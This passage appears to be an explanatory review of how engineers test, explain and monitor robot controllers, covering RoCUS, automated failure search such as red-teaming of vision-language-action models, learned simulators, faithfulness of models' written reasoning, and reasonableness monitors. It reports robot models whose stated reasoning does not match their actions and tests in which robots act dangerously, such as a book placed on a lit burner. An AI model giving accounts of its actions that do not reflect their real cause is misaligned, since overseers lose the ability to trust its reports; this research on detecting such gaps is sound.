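Suppose an engineer wants to know when the coffee robot passes close to the person in the armchair. The behaviour is the smallest gap between the mug and that person's head, and the target is zero. In 1,000 ordinary simulated runs, the gap is below 35 centimetres in 100 of them. That fraction matches an α of 0.1, so √3σ is 35 centimetres and σ is about 20 centimetres.

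In the current task, the robot passes 40 centimetres from the reader, so the exponential part of the weight is exp(−40²/800), or 0.135. The proposed task moves the chair nearer to the route. The robot now passes at 30 centimetres, which gives 0.325, but people put the chair there only a quarter as often. The ratio of the weights is

(0.325 × 0.25) / (0.135 × 1) = 0.60.

If the random number is 0.45, the program moves to the new task. If it is 0.8, the program records the old task again. A search for the worst case would always choose the task with the closer pass, however unusual the furniture.

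Zhou and colleagues collected 10,000 samples per search and discarded the first 5,000 because they might still reflect the starting point. This took one to three hours on a consumer computer.

### Measuring a trajectory

RoCUS comes with six kinds of behaviour measure:

- the length of the trajectory
- its average velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes)
- its deviation from a straight line
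- clearance from obstacles
- velocity near obstacles
- legibility, or how well an observer could predict the goal from the movement

Two of them have the formulas

clearance = (1/L) ∫ d ds,

near-obstacle velocity = ∫ (v/d) ds / ∫ (1/d) ds,

where L is the length of the path, d the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the speed and ds a short step along the path.

The choice of formula affects how clearly a measure shows a close pass. Suppose the coffee robot drives eight metres and stays two metres from everything, except for one metre of the route on which the mug is ten centimetres from the reader. Its average clearance is (7 × 2 + 1 × 0.1)/8, or 1.76 metres, which sounds safe. Near-obstacle velocity gives the close part much more weight. If the robot drives at one metre per second but slows to half that beside the reader, its near-obstacle velocity is 0.63 metres per second. An engineer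 worried about close passes should use the smallest distance instead of the average, and RoCUS accepts custom measures of this kind.

### Two habits and their causes

Zhou and colleagues first applied RoCUS to the simulated robot that crosses an arena of irregular obstacles. They compared three controllers: the network that had learned by imitation, a planner that grows a tree of random paths until one reaches the goal, and a hand-designed formula, called a dynamical system, that steers the robot toward the goal and around each obstacle. They also tested a seven-joint arm, whose learned controller was trained by reinforcement learning.

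The table gives the average behaviour value in ordinary tasks (the prior), followed by the average in the tasks that RoCUS collected (the posterior).

| Behaviour sought | Dynamical system | Learned controller | Random-tree planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: least deviation from a straight line | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Arena: least clearance | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
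| Arena: most clearance | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Arm: least deviation from a straight line | 0.980 → 0.913 | 0.858 → 0.762 | 1.223 → 0.897 |
| Arm: least movement of the hand | 0.934 → 0.623 | 0.958 → 0.691 | 3.741 → 1.192 |

Every value moved in the intended direction, though some only slightly. In the search for straight paths across the arena, the deviation fell by about two thirds for the two hand-designed controllers but by only a fifth for the imitation learner.

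The plotted trajectories showed that the imitation learner tended to keep left, whereas the other two controllers passed obstacles on either side about equally often. A map of the collected tasks showed obstacles right beside the imitation learner's path, which revealed that it also tended to steer close to them.

Smoothing the demonstrations caused the tight steering. The random-tree planner produces jagged paths, so a program repeatedly moved each point to the midpoint between its two neighbours, unless that would cause a collision. This pulled each path taut, like a string around a corner.

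Zhou and colleagues attribute the leftward habit to chance. They could have tested this by retraining the network several times, since chance should produce a rightward habit about as often, but they do not report doing so.

### Repairing an arm

The arm had to reach targets on either side of a T-shaped divider on a table. The dynamical system succeeded in fewer than 15% of attempts, although it always succeeded in a simulation of the hand alone. The researchers searched for the targets at which the hand finished closest to its goal, rather than collecting failures, and all the successes were on the left.

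This indicated that the controller was steering only the hand around the divider, so the forearm or elbow could catch on the edge. The arrangement of the joints made this more common on the right. The researchers had set the controller to treat the divider's edges as extending 10 centimetres further than they did. They increased this margin to 20 centimetres, which kept the whole arm farther away. A new search found successful runs on both sides. Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement as drastic but give no success rate for the repaired controller.

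The engineers used the pattern in the arm's successes to work out which part of the design to change, though they had to know how the arm's joints move to interpret that pattern. With the failure rate alone, they would have learned only that the arm needed work.

### Why the most extreme runs are a poor sample

A simpler method is to run the controller on N random tasks and keep the k runs that show the behaviour most strongly. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the dynamical system in the arena, looking for straight paths. The selected runs were too ordinary to show any pattern when N was small, but when N was large, nearly all of them had a completely open diagonal corridor, where any controller would go straight.

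RoCUS found a less obvious pattern in which many of the straightest runs had obstacles at the two ends of the corridor. This controller keeps bending around an obstacle after passing it, and obstacles in those positions happened to hold it on a straight line. This tendency did not show up when only the most extreme runs were kept.

An engineer could adjust the ratio of k to N until the selection looked right, much as they choose α in RoCUS. But the top-k method would still discard runs just below the cut-off and count every run above it equally. It would also need five million runs to collect 5,000 examples of a behaviour that occurs in one task out of 1,000. Most of RoCUS's runs fall near the behaviour, but successive samples resemble one another, so 5,000 of them contain less information than 5,000 independent examples.

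### What RoCUS cannot find

RoCUS needs thousands of repeatable runs, so in practice it has to be used in a simulator. On a real arm, 10,000 runs of 30 seconds would take more than 80 hours, not counting the time to put the objects back.

The search also needs a realistic distribution of tasks. Designers usually base such distributions on real-world data or expert knowledge, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). There is plenty of data on road traffic but little on where people put their armchairs. If the engineer assumes that chairs are always against a wall, the search will give almost no weight to the task in which the robot carries coffee past someone's ear.

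Finally, somebody has to think of a behaviour before RoCUS can search for it. The researchers noticed the robot's preference for the left by chance, while looking at plots from a search for straight paths, and they might never have seen it if they had searched for jerky movements instead.

Zhou and colleagues interpreted all the results themselves and left the design of a user interface to future work. They did not test whether other engineers could use RoCUS to find faults, or whether it worked better than watching ordinary runs. Testing whether verbal or causal explanations help engineers requires separate experiments.

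### Behaviour measures for large robot models

The networks in these experiments were tiny, with two hidden layers of 200 units. Vision-language-action models are far larger, but a behaviour function is computed from the trajectory alone, so researchers can apply the same kinds of measure to them.

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) compared five robot models on eight simulated two-armed tasks, such as lifting a tray. It measured jerk, path length, collisions, dropped objects and coordination between the arms, as well as success rate. The model with the highest success rate on a task also scored best on another measure in only 34 of 104 comparisons. When packing a box, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of attempts and a smaller model, ACT, in 48%, but ACT's movements had a quarter of the jerk and its paths were much shorter.

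A failed controller that barely moves will also have a low jerk value and look smooth, so *Beyond Task Success* (2026) recommends checking for runs with little motion. In *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), Higham, Izzo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only successful runs. They changed the simulated scenes in seven ways, including lighting, camera angle and instruction wording, and compared the robots' movements with those in the original scenes.

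In one run with a different camera angle, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate. The run counted as a success, but the extra jerk and gripper movement showed that something had gone wrong. Higham and colleagues also found cases where two models had similar success rates after the same change but their movements differed substantially. However, leaving out the failures can mislead engineers, because if a change makes the hardest runs fail, the remaining runs may look smooth only because they were easier.

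### Automated search for failures

Researchers have also applied automated failure search to large robot models. *RoboMD* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to search for conditions in which a controller fails. Engineers can then use that program to predict whether a situation they have not tried is likely to cause a failure. *RedVLA* (2026) focuses on physical danger. In one of its tests, a robot trying to open a drawer pushed against an obstruction with more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram object. In another, a robot was told to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it, but the robot put a book on the lit burner.

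Searches for failures still tend to find the same one repeatedly. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a search that only maximised failure with one that also rewarded variety. Both searches adjusted 25 numbers that set some colours and the positions of objects, the camera and the light. A repair step kept each scene consistent with the instruction. For example, if the task was to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the two objects had to stay close together.

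The Q-DEG method runs the model four times in each scene and calculates the failure rate. A scene in which all four runs fail scores zero, because the task may be impossible there. Q-DEG also records the model's internal activity at the start of the run, reduces it to two numbers and uses them to place the scene in a grid of 10,000 cells. A scene earns a high reward if it causes more failures than earlier scenes in its cell, which steers the search towards new kinds of scene. A search that only maximised failure clustered around a few arrangements.

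Zhao and colleagues then trained each model further on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes. For π0.5, the success rate on difficult scenes not used in training rose from 38.0% to 81.8%, while the rate on the standard tasks fell slightly, from 98.4% to 95.6%. For an older model, π0-FAST, the same training raised success on the difficult scenes only from 54.8% to 56.1% and lowered it on the standard tasks from 96.8% to 89.6%. In a test on a real arm, the version of π0.5 trained with Q-DEG moved the gripper to the correct bowl more consistently than the others.

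Q-DEG finds varied failures, but unlike RoCUS it does not account for how likely a scene is. It also scores only success and failure, so if a robot always delivered the coffee but brushed past the reader each time, Q-DEG would not detect the problem. An engineer could replace the failure rate with a behaviour function and multiply the score by the probability of the scene. That would still require a simulator with a realistic reader, armchair and mug.

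### Simulators that learn from video

Engineers build a conventional simulator by hand, object by object, and find cloth, liquids and people especially hard to simulate. A learned simulator, or world model, is a video model like the one in which Google DeepMind ran its controllers. Learned simulators are appealing because testing real robots takes a lot of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of one robot model in which 2,500 real runs took 100 hours of such work.

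The test begins with a real photograph of the scene. The controller chooses an action, the learned simulator generates the next images, and the controller responds to them. A person or an AI model then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. Errors accumulate because each generated image is the starting point for the next. After analysing 324,000 simulated segments, Ma and colleagues concluded that it matters more for the simulator to follow the robot's actions faithfully over a long run than to produce realistic pictures.

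### How well simulated results predict real ones

Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 when the points on a plot of one against the other lie exactly on a rising straight line. A high correlation does not mean that the simulated rates are right, because a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

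Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, penalises a simulator for ranking controllers in the wrong order. For each controller, engineers look at the pairs that include it and that the simulator misorders, and take the largest real difference in success rate. They then average these values across all controllers. Suppose three controllers succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real runs, and the simulator swaps the last two. The violations are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the average is about 0.07.

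Some correlations between simulated and real results are strong. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced a real-world ranking of eight controllers using 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six controllers over 90 real sessions each. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* also measured how well a video model predicted the effect of changes to the scene, such as a new tablecloth or an unfamiliar object. The seven learned simulators tested in *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did much worse.

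| Test | What it compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Eight controllers, against real robots | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six controllers, against real robots | 0.983 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One controller under different scene changes, against real robots | 0.86 |
| Zhang and colleagues, best of seven | Five controllers within each task, against a physics simulator | 0.597 |

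The tests differ in difficulty, which probably explains part of the gap. It is easier to rank controllers by their average over many tasks than within a single task, as Zhang and colleagues did. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the simulator also received each controller's recorded actions, so the controllers never had to react to a faulty image. But noise alone does not explain the low figure, because when Zhang and colleagues ran the physics simulator a second time, its results correlated with the first set at 0.942.

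Simulators can also score a controller too low or too high. Google DeepMind's simulator ranked eight versions of a controller correctly but underestimated how often each one succeeded. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, and both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier. One reason scores can be too high is that a simulator can show a success that should not have happened. The baseline in *DreamTrue* (2026) sometimes showed a task being completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Further training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator.

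Even a learned simulator's settings can change which controller appears better. These simulators generate images in several steps, and using fewer steps saves time. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some simulators limited to two steps reversed the real ranking of two controllers.

### Predicting how a controller fails

An engineer looking for a fault needs to know more than the success rate, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether each learned simulator reproduced the kind of failure, the stage at which it happened and the conditions that caused it.

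The simulators did badly on all three. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one controller actually failed at grasping the small block in 66% of runs and at placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, a learned simulator, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on it would have worked on placing when the bigger problem was grasping. Across the seven simulators, the correlation for the stage of failure ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 when the researchers repeated the reference runs.

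They also looked at small changes in a scene that caused a large drop in success. When they turned a bottle by 20 degrees, one controller's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Four of the learned simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the predictions understated the change in success rate.

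Errors in a learned simulator are a serious problem for any method like RoCUS that searches for unusual behaviour. Some of what the search finds will be the simulator's mistakes, and it may miss real faults because the simulator smooths them over. For now, learned simulators are better suited to choosing between versions of a controller than to diagnosing one.

Simulators can suggest dangers for engineers to check on real hardware. Google DeepMind's team used an AI model to create scenes in which the danger depended on both what the robot saw and what it was told to do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. But each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes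 appeared from nowhere. The team did not report how many of the dangers predicted in simulation were false alarms, or how many of the real robot's dangerous behaviours never appeared in simulation.

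## Do explanations help engineers find and repair faults?

A search can show an engineer where a controller misbehaves without showing why. In a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot with one arm carries cups from a sink to a shelf. It drops nearly every cup it carries past a sunny window, but hardly any elsewhere. The cups may still be wet and slip, or glare may hide them from the camera. The network may also have learned to open the gripper whenever the image is bright, because the people who demonstrated the task often set cups down on a sunlit windowsill. Rubber fingertips would prevent slipping and a camera filter might fix the glare, but correcting a response learned from the demonstrations requires new demonstrations.

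A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the behaviour. In this example the cause is the robot's habit of opening its hand, though the engineer doesn't know that yet. "The cup was wet" is only plausible, and an engineer who believed it would fit rubber fingertips, which wouldn't stop the hand from opening.

### Summaries of what a robot generally does

A policy summary describes a controller's behaviour over many situations. In 2017, Hayes and Shah proposed a method for generating one in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. The engineer writes a list of yes-or-no conditions, each with a phrase in plain English, such as "holding a cup" or "near the window". As the robot works, a program records what it does and which conditions hold. To answer "When do you open the gripper?", the program collects the situations in which the robot opened it.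 It then looks for the shortest combination of conditions that is true in those situations and no others, and turns it into a sentence.

Away from the shelf, the cup robot opens its gripper in two recorded situations, one with a wet cup and one with a dry cup. The program simplifies them like this:

(holding a cup AND near the window AND wet) OR (holding a cup AND near the window AND dry) = holding a cup AND near the window.

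The summary usefully rules out wetness, but it can only contain conditions from the engineer's list. If brightness isn't on the list, the engineer gets back "near the window", which was already obvious.

### Why the robot did one thing and not another

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Here the question is why the gripper opened instead of staying closed. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of explanation in robotics, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) sort such questions using Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The bottom rung is seeing what tends to occur together, which is all a policy summary does. The middle rung is predicting what an action will change. Contrastive questions like the one about the gripper belong on the top rung, which is imagining how a past event would have gone if something had been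 different.

To answer a counterfactual question, a program needs a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others. The program takes the values recorded in the failed run, changes one or more of them, and calculates what would have happened. It then reports a change that would have led to success. For the cup robot, the answer might be that the gripper opened because the image brightness was 0.9 and would have stayed closed at 0.5.

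An explanation is only as good as the causal model it relies on. Engineers can often work out this model for a hand-written skill from its code, but for a large neural network they have to run the network on altered inputs and see what changes.

### Tracing a failure to one component

Many robots combine several programs, so after a failure engineers must first find out which one was responsible. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each program its own explainer. The paper used a wheeled home robot with five programs, which plan tasks, navigate, speak, ask people for help, and recommend pizzas from the available ingredients. Language models explain the plans and the navigation logs. A causal model of the kind described above explains failed requests for help, a fixed sentence explains speech that runs out of time, and LIME, a standard tool, ranks the ingredients by how much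 they influenced the choice of pizza.

When a user asks a question, a selector checks whether the plan was invalid or a component failed. If so, it calls the matching explainer. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

The researchers set up 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the way or a robot still plugged into its charger. They ran three versions of the task in each situation and asked three questions about every run, which gave 180 explanations per method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

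| Method | Named the root cause | Included a false statement | Correct overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model with all logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

*An explanation is correct overall if it names the root cause and includes nothing false.*

The merged version's main problem was irrelevant information. For the robot on its charger, it gave the right cause but also reported a mistake in the plan that didn't exist. An engineer who received that answer would have had two faults to investigate instead of one.

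Three authors labelled the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and rarely disagreed. But the researchers had caused all the failures themselves and had given the navigation explainer a long list of examples of what can go wrong, so HEXAR may do worse on faults that nobody anticipated. The experiment measured whether explanations were correct, but did not test whether they helped anyone repair a robot faster. Love and colleagues leave studies with users to future work.

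Logs would help engineers diagnose the dropped cups, up to a point. If they contain a command to open the gripper, the cup did not simply slip, and the fault lies in the controller. Love and colleagues also describe an earlier system, REFLECT, that summarizes events from the robot's plan, camera images and sound. It checks whether each step reached its goal, then uses a language model to explain the failure. The sound of a cup crashing would help such a system time the drop. But a vision-language-action model is a single component, and ordinary logs record only its inputs and outputs.

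### Looking inside the network

The next step is to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the camera image and the movement. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes itself as the first attempt to apply such methods, developed for language models, to large robot models. It reports that altering certain internal signals changes a robot's speed and height. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have read more abstract information from activations, such as the spatial relationships between objects.

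A single activation usually mixes many quantities, so reading it directly tells an engineer little. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separate the quantities with a method called MIND:

1. Record the activations during many runs and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations x from a few reusable patterns, called features. The rebuilt list is x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ, where b is a constant, uᵢ is a feature and αᵢ is its strength. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ. The second term penalises strength, so most features are off at any moment.
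2. Compare each feature with a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is on, and if the feature is on in enough of the cases where the concept is true. The name must also hold up in runs that played no part in choosing it.
3. If the name describes a coming action, hold the feature at a high value while the robot runs, and check that the robot does what the name predicts.
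4. Compare the features in a new run with those in successful runs. If they differ too much, raise an alarm and list the named features that contributed most to it.

When a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off, MIND classifies the fault as closing too early.

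Ahmed and colleagues tested step 3 on a robot model called OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, holding one feature high made the arm move as predicted in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Random features had no such effect. On another model, π0.5, the named features separated failed from successful runs about as well as the raw activations did, with half as many false alarms.

Earlier researchers found that at most one feature in ten was general and the rest responded only to particular scenes or runs. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how those researchers trained the autoencoder and chose the names. In the cup example, MIND might show that "gripper opening next" was on while "cup above the shelf" was off. Like a policy summary, it would not show bright light unless somebody had put it on the list of concepts.

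Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether robot models move toward objects or toward remembered places. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then substituted them for its activations at every step of a different task in a different scene. If the activations represented "pick up the cup", the robot should reach for the cup in the new scene. π0.5 instead repeated the old movement in 99.6% of episodes. The effect was weaker in two other models, at 52% and 57%.

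Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real arm after moving a block by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm opened its gripper at the recorded position, even when it had picked up the wrong block or nothing at all. They conclude that the activations encode positions in the workspace, which would explain why such models often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because overwriting the last stages of the calculation leaves the new scene little influence on the movement. Still, it gives the engineer another possible explanation, that the cup robot is responding to a place and not to the light.

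### Testing a stated reason

Some robot models generate a few sentences of reasoning before each action. This text is convenient for an engineer but may have little to do with the movement. Suppose that when the cup robot is near the window, its controller generates text saying that the cup is slipping and should be put down. The engineer can test whether that reasoning explains the movement by changing one factor at a time and repeating the run.

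| Change | Cups dropped out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Dry the cup first | 36 |
| Close the blind | 3 |
| Point a bright lamp at the camera, far from the window | 34 |

The robot still drops the cup after it has been dried, so the text blaming the wet cup is not a faithful explanation. Closing the blind prevents the fault, but it also hides the view outside. Using a lamp in another part of the room reproduces the fault, which rules out both the view and the location as the cause.

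The engineer can also leave the scene alone and edit the text. If the reasoning causes the movement, replacing "put the cup down" with "keep hold of the cup" should keep the gripper closed. But a network may react to any change of wording, whatever it means. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

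Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original),

where D is the average distance between the trajectories that follow from two versions of the text. If an edit moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change of meaning accounts for 0.5 metres. A further check is to put the model's own text back unedited, which should change nothing.

### Do robot models act on their stated reasons?

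Text and movement can agree without the text's meaning having any influence. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three driving models in a simulator. ORION's stated intention matched its change in speed most consistently. The researchers gave ORION a text that made it plan to travel 0.44 metres less on average over three seconds. The same words shuffled into nonsense reduced the distance by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect, so ORION was responding to something in the text other than its meaning.

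In Alpamayo 1.5, the text matched the change in speed less often, but its meaning strongly influenced the driving. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the model travelled 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds. The simulator's images were unlike its training images, which probably made it depend more on the text than it would on a real road.

Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real driving and found a smaller effect. Reversing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, while blanking out the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about five times as much effect as changing its meaning.

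They also compared the direction stated in each model's text with the side on which its path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, no better than chance. This measure may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose text often describes small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left as stated and still end up further right. AutoVLA's high score does not make its text faithful, because changing the meaning of that text barely changes the car's path.

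Manalu and colleagues then erased the objects given as reasons in the models' explanations, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new explanations never mentioned the erased object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, did the reverse and added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. They had trained one model to keep its text consistent with both the scene and its movement. Its text and path both responded properly to the hazard in 7.6% of cases, compared with about 4.5% for three other models, a difference of about two scenes. The researchers note that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model can learn to produce text that matches its movement even if something else determines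 that movement.

Asking a model about causes is no substitute for these tests. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have moved off if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at planning a path for the altered situation.

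### Grippers that do not follow the text

The evidence closest to the dropped cup comes from a simulated arm. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten actions. Whenever the text described an upcoming grasp or release, they measured how the gripper's fingers moved next. The fingers moved as described in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and no more than two millimetres in the remaining 76.1%. Some of the cases with little movement may not be errors, because the text can describe a grasp before the arm is close enough to make it. This difference in timing doesn't easily explain why the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened after text that described a release.

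They also replaced the entire text in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences are within the margin of error.

However, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that the same model's text can matter a great deal. They used a scene that allowed ten different tasks, so the arm needed words to select the right one. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying the correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%. Together, the two results suggest that the text can influence which object the arm reaches for but has little control over when the gripper opens. An engineer would therefore have to test each kind of statement separately.

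Designers can also make a robot's actions depend less on the text it writes. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took models that reason before acting and replaced their reasoning with a wrong version, which cut a score for navigation decisions from 72% to 12%. They then trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards, and these models were better at driving and handling objects. An explanation written after the decision cannot have caused it, though it may still describe the cause correctly. Developers who adopt this order for its performance will have to check the explanations by changing the scene, because editing the text can no longer affect the action.

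### From explanation to repair

If a robot's written reasoning does drive its actions, correcting that reasoning can repair its behaviour. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which a robot's reasoning was rewritten once per run using human feedback. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The corrections helped individual runs but did not fix the fault in the controller.

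Karnik and colleagues automated the correction by training a separate network to predict when a piece of reasoning was going wrong and steer the model towards better wording. For Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate in 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. For DeepThinkVLA, correct statements about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. The arm's success rate stayed at about 78%, however, so an engineer who looked only at the text would have wrongly thought that the repair had improved the arm's performance.

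*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) corrects a robot's actions to match its written plan, without changing the plan. The robot's model writes the plan and proposes several sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, and a vision-language model picks the one that best fits the plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The method works only if the plan is right, and it needs a simulator that can run fast enough for the robot to use.

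None of these experiments compared engineers who had explanations with engineers who didn't. A direct test would give both groups the same faulty controllers and measure how many faults each group repaired and how quickly. Asking engineers whether an explanation was clear or satisfying would not show whether it helped, since they might rate "the cup was wet" highly even if it didn't help them repair the fault.

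The engineer with the cup robot now has good evidence that bright light makes the gripper open. The obvious repair is to train the controller on new demonstrations in which people carry cups past sunlit windows without letting go. The engineer should then repeat the runs with the window and the lamp. If the robot carries cups safely past the window but still drops them under the lamp, it has learned an exception for that window but still tends to open its gripper in bright light.

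## Can a robot detect its own unreasonable behaviour while it runs?

No test finds every fault, so engineers often add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the controller's behaviour while it runs and flags or stops anything doubtful. Existing monitors can detect outputs that contradict common sense and some failures shortly before they happen. They are much less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, and most monitors designed for current robot models detect signs of failure rather than unreasonable behaviour.

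### Checking an output against common sense

Gilpin (2018), in *Reasonableness Monitors*, proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbouring parts are doing. If it cannot, either a part or the communication between parts has failed. A reasonableness monitor applies this idea to one component by checking its output against commonsense knowledge and rules, then outputs the reasons for its judgement. The monitor doesn't need access to the component's internals, so it can also monitor a network whose design is secret.

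Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, built a version for two kinds of output: descriptions of a scene, such as an image-recognition system might produce, and driving plans. It has five parts:

- The log records the output as short statements that link a subject to an object, such as "wall, cross, street".
- The knowledge base is ConceptNet, a public network of everyday facts, many of the form "a dog is an animal".
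- The rules for scenes come from a 1970s theory by Roger Schank, which reduces verbs to a few basic acts such as moving, grasping and eating. The driving rules come from the Massachusetts driver's manual.
- The reasoner applies the rules to the log and keeps track of which facts and rules led to each conclusion.
- The last part turns that record into a written justification.

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, works through the description "a mailbox crosses the street". The monitor marks the mailbox as the actor and "crosses" as the verb. It then follows "is a" links through ConceptNet from the verb to the nearest basic act, which is moving. Similar links classify the mailbox as an object. Under the rules, only a person, an animal or a vehicle can move by itself, so the monitor labels the description unreasonable. In a similar case, a moving laptop, the justification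 is that the laptop "is an object that cannot move on its own".

If the description says the mailbox crosses the street "in a hurricane", the monitor accepts it instead. Hurricanes are on a short hand-written list of extreme conditions that can push things around, so the monitor replaces the act of moving with the act of propelling, which the rules allow here.

### What the 2019 tests measured

Gilpin and Kagal's monitor correctly judged 82% of 100 scene descriptions and all 24 driving plans. In a separate study, 100 people recruited online rated how convincing 40 of its explanations were, giving an average score of 3.94 out of 5.

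The perfect score on driving shows little. The 24 cases are all the combinations of four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or none), three actions (go, turn or stop) and a pedestrian being present or absent. Gilpin and Kagal wrote both the rules and the cases, so the result mainly confirms that the program applied the rules as they intended. No case included a cyclist, a lorry blocking the lane or a pedestrian whom the car had failed to detect. They expected that a working vehicle would need more complex rules and that accuracy might fall.

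The scene descriptions were harder for the monitor, which rejected ten reasonable ones and accepted eight unreasonable ones. Gilpin traced 14 of the 18 errors to ConceptNet and the other four to the program that parses the sentences. But the researchers had written the descriptions by hand, and real image-recognition systems tend to make a different kind of mistake. If such a system mistakes a mailbox for a person, it reports a person crossing the street, and the monitor accepts the description because it is reasonable.

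A convincing explanation can still be wrong if the facts behind it are wrong. The monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because it concluded that a hamburger is an animal and can move on its own. This followed from ConceptNet, which linked hamburgers to food and food to animals. Anyone would notice that mistake, but "the light is green, so it is reasonable to go" is as convincing when the camera has misread a red light as when the light is green. Participants in the study rated how convincing the explanations were, but the study didn't test whether they could tell correct judgements from wrong ones.

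The justification is also faithful only to the monitor's reasoning. It lists the rules that led to the verdict, but doesn't explain why the image-recognition system reported a moving mailbox.

### When components disagree

Gilpin's later system puts a reasonableness monitor around each component and adds an "explanation synthesizer", which compares their explanations and chooses which component to trust. The choice follows a ranked list of priorities: the passengers' safety, their sense of safety, their comfort, and efficiency.

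Gilpin wrote out only the passenger safety rule in full. Under this rule, a passenger is safe if the car keeps its speed and direction and there is no threat. A threat is an object that is large, moving and close. The program breaks the rule into simple statements and checks each against the components' explanations. If one component reports a threat and gives sound reasons, the program gives that report priority over a contradictory one from a component whose own monitor has found it unreasonable.

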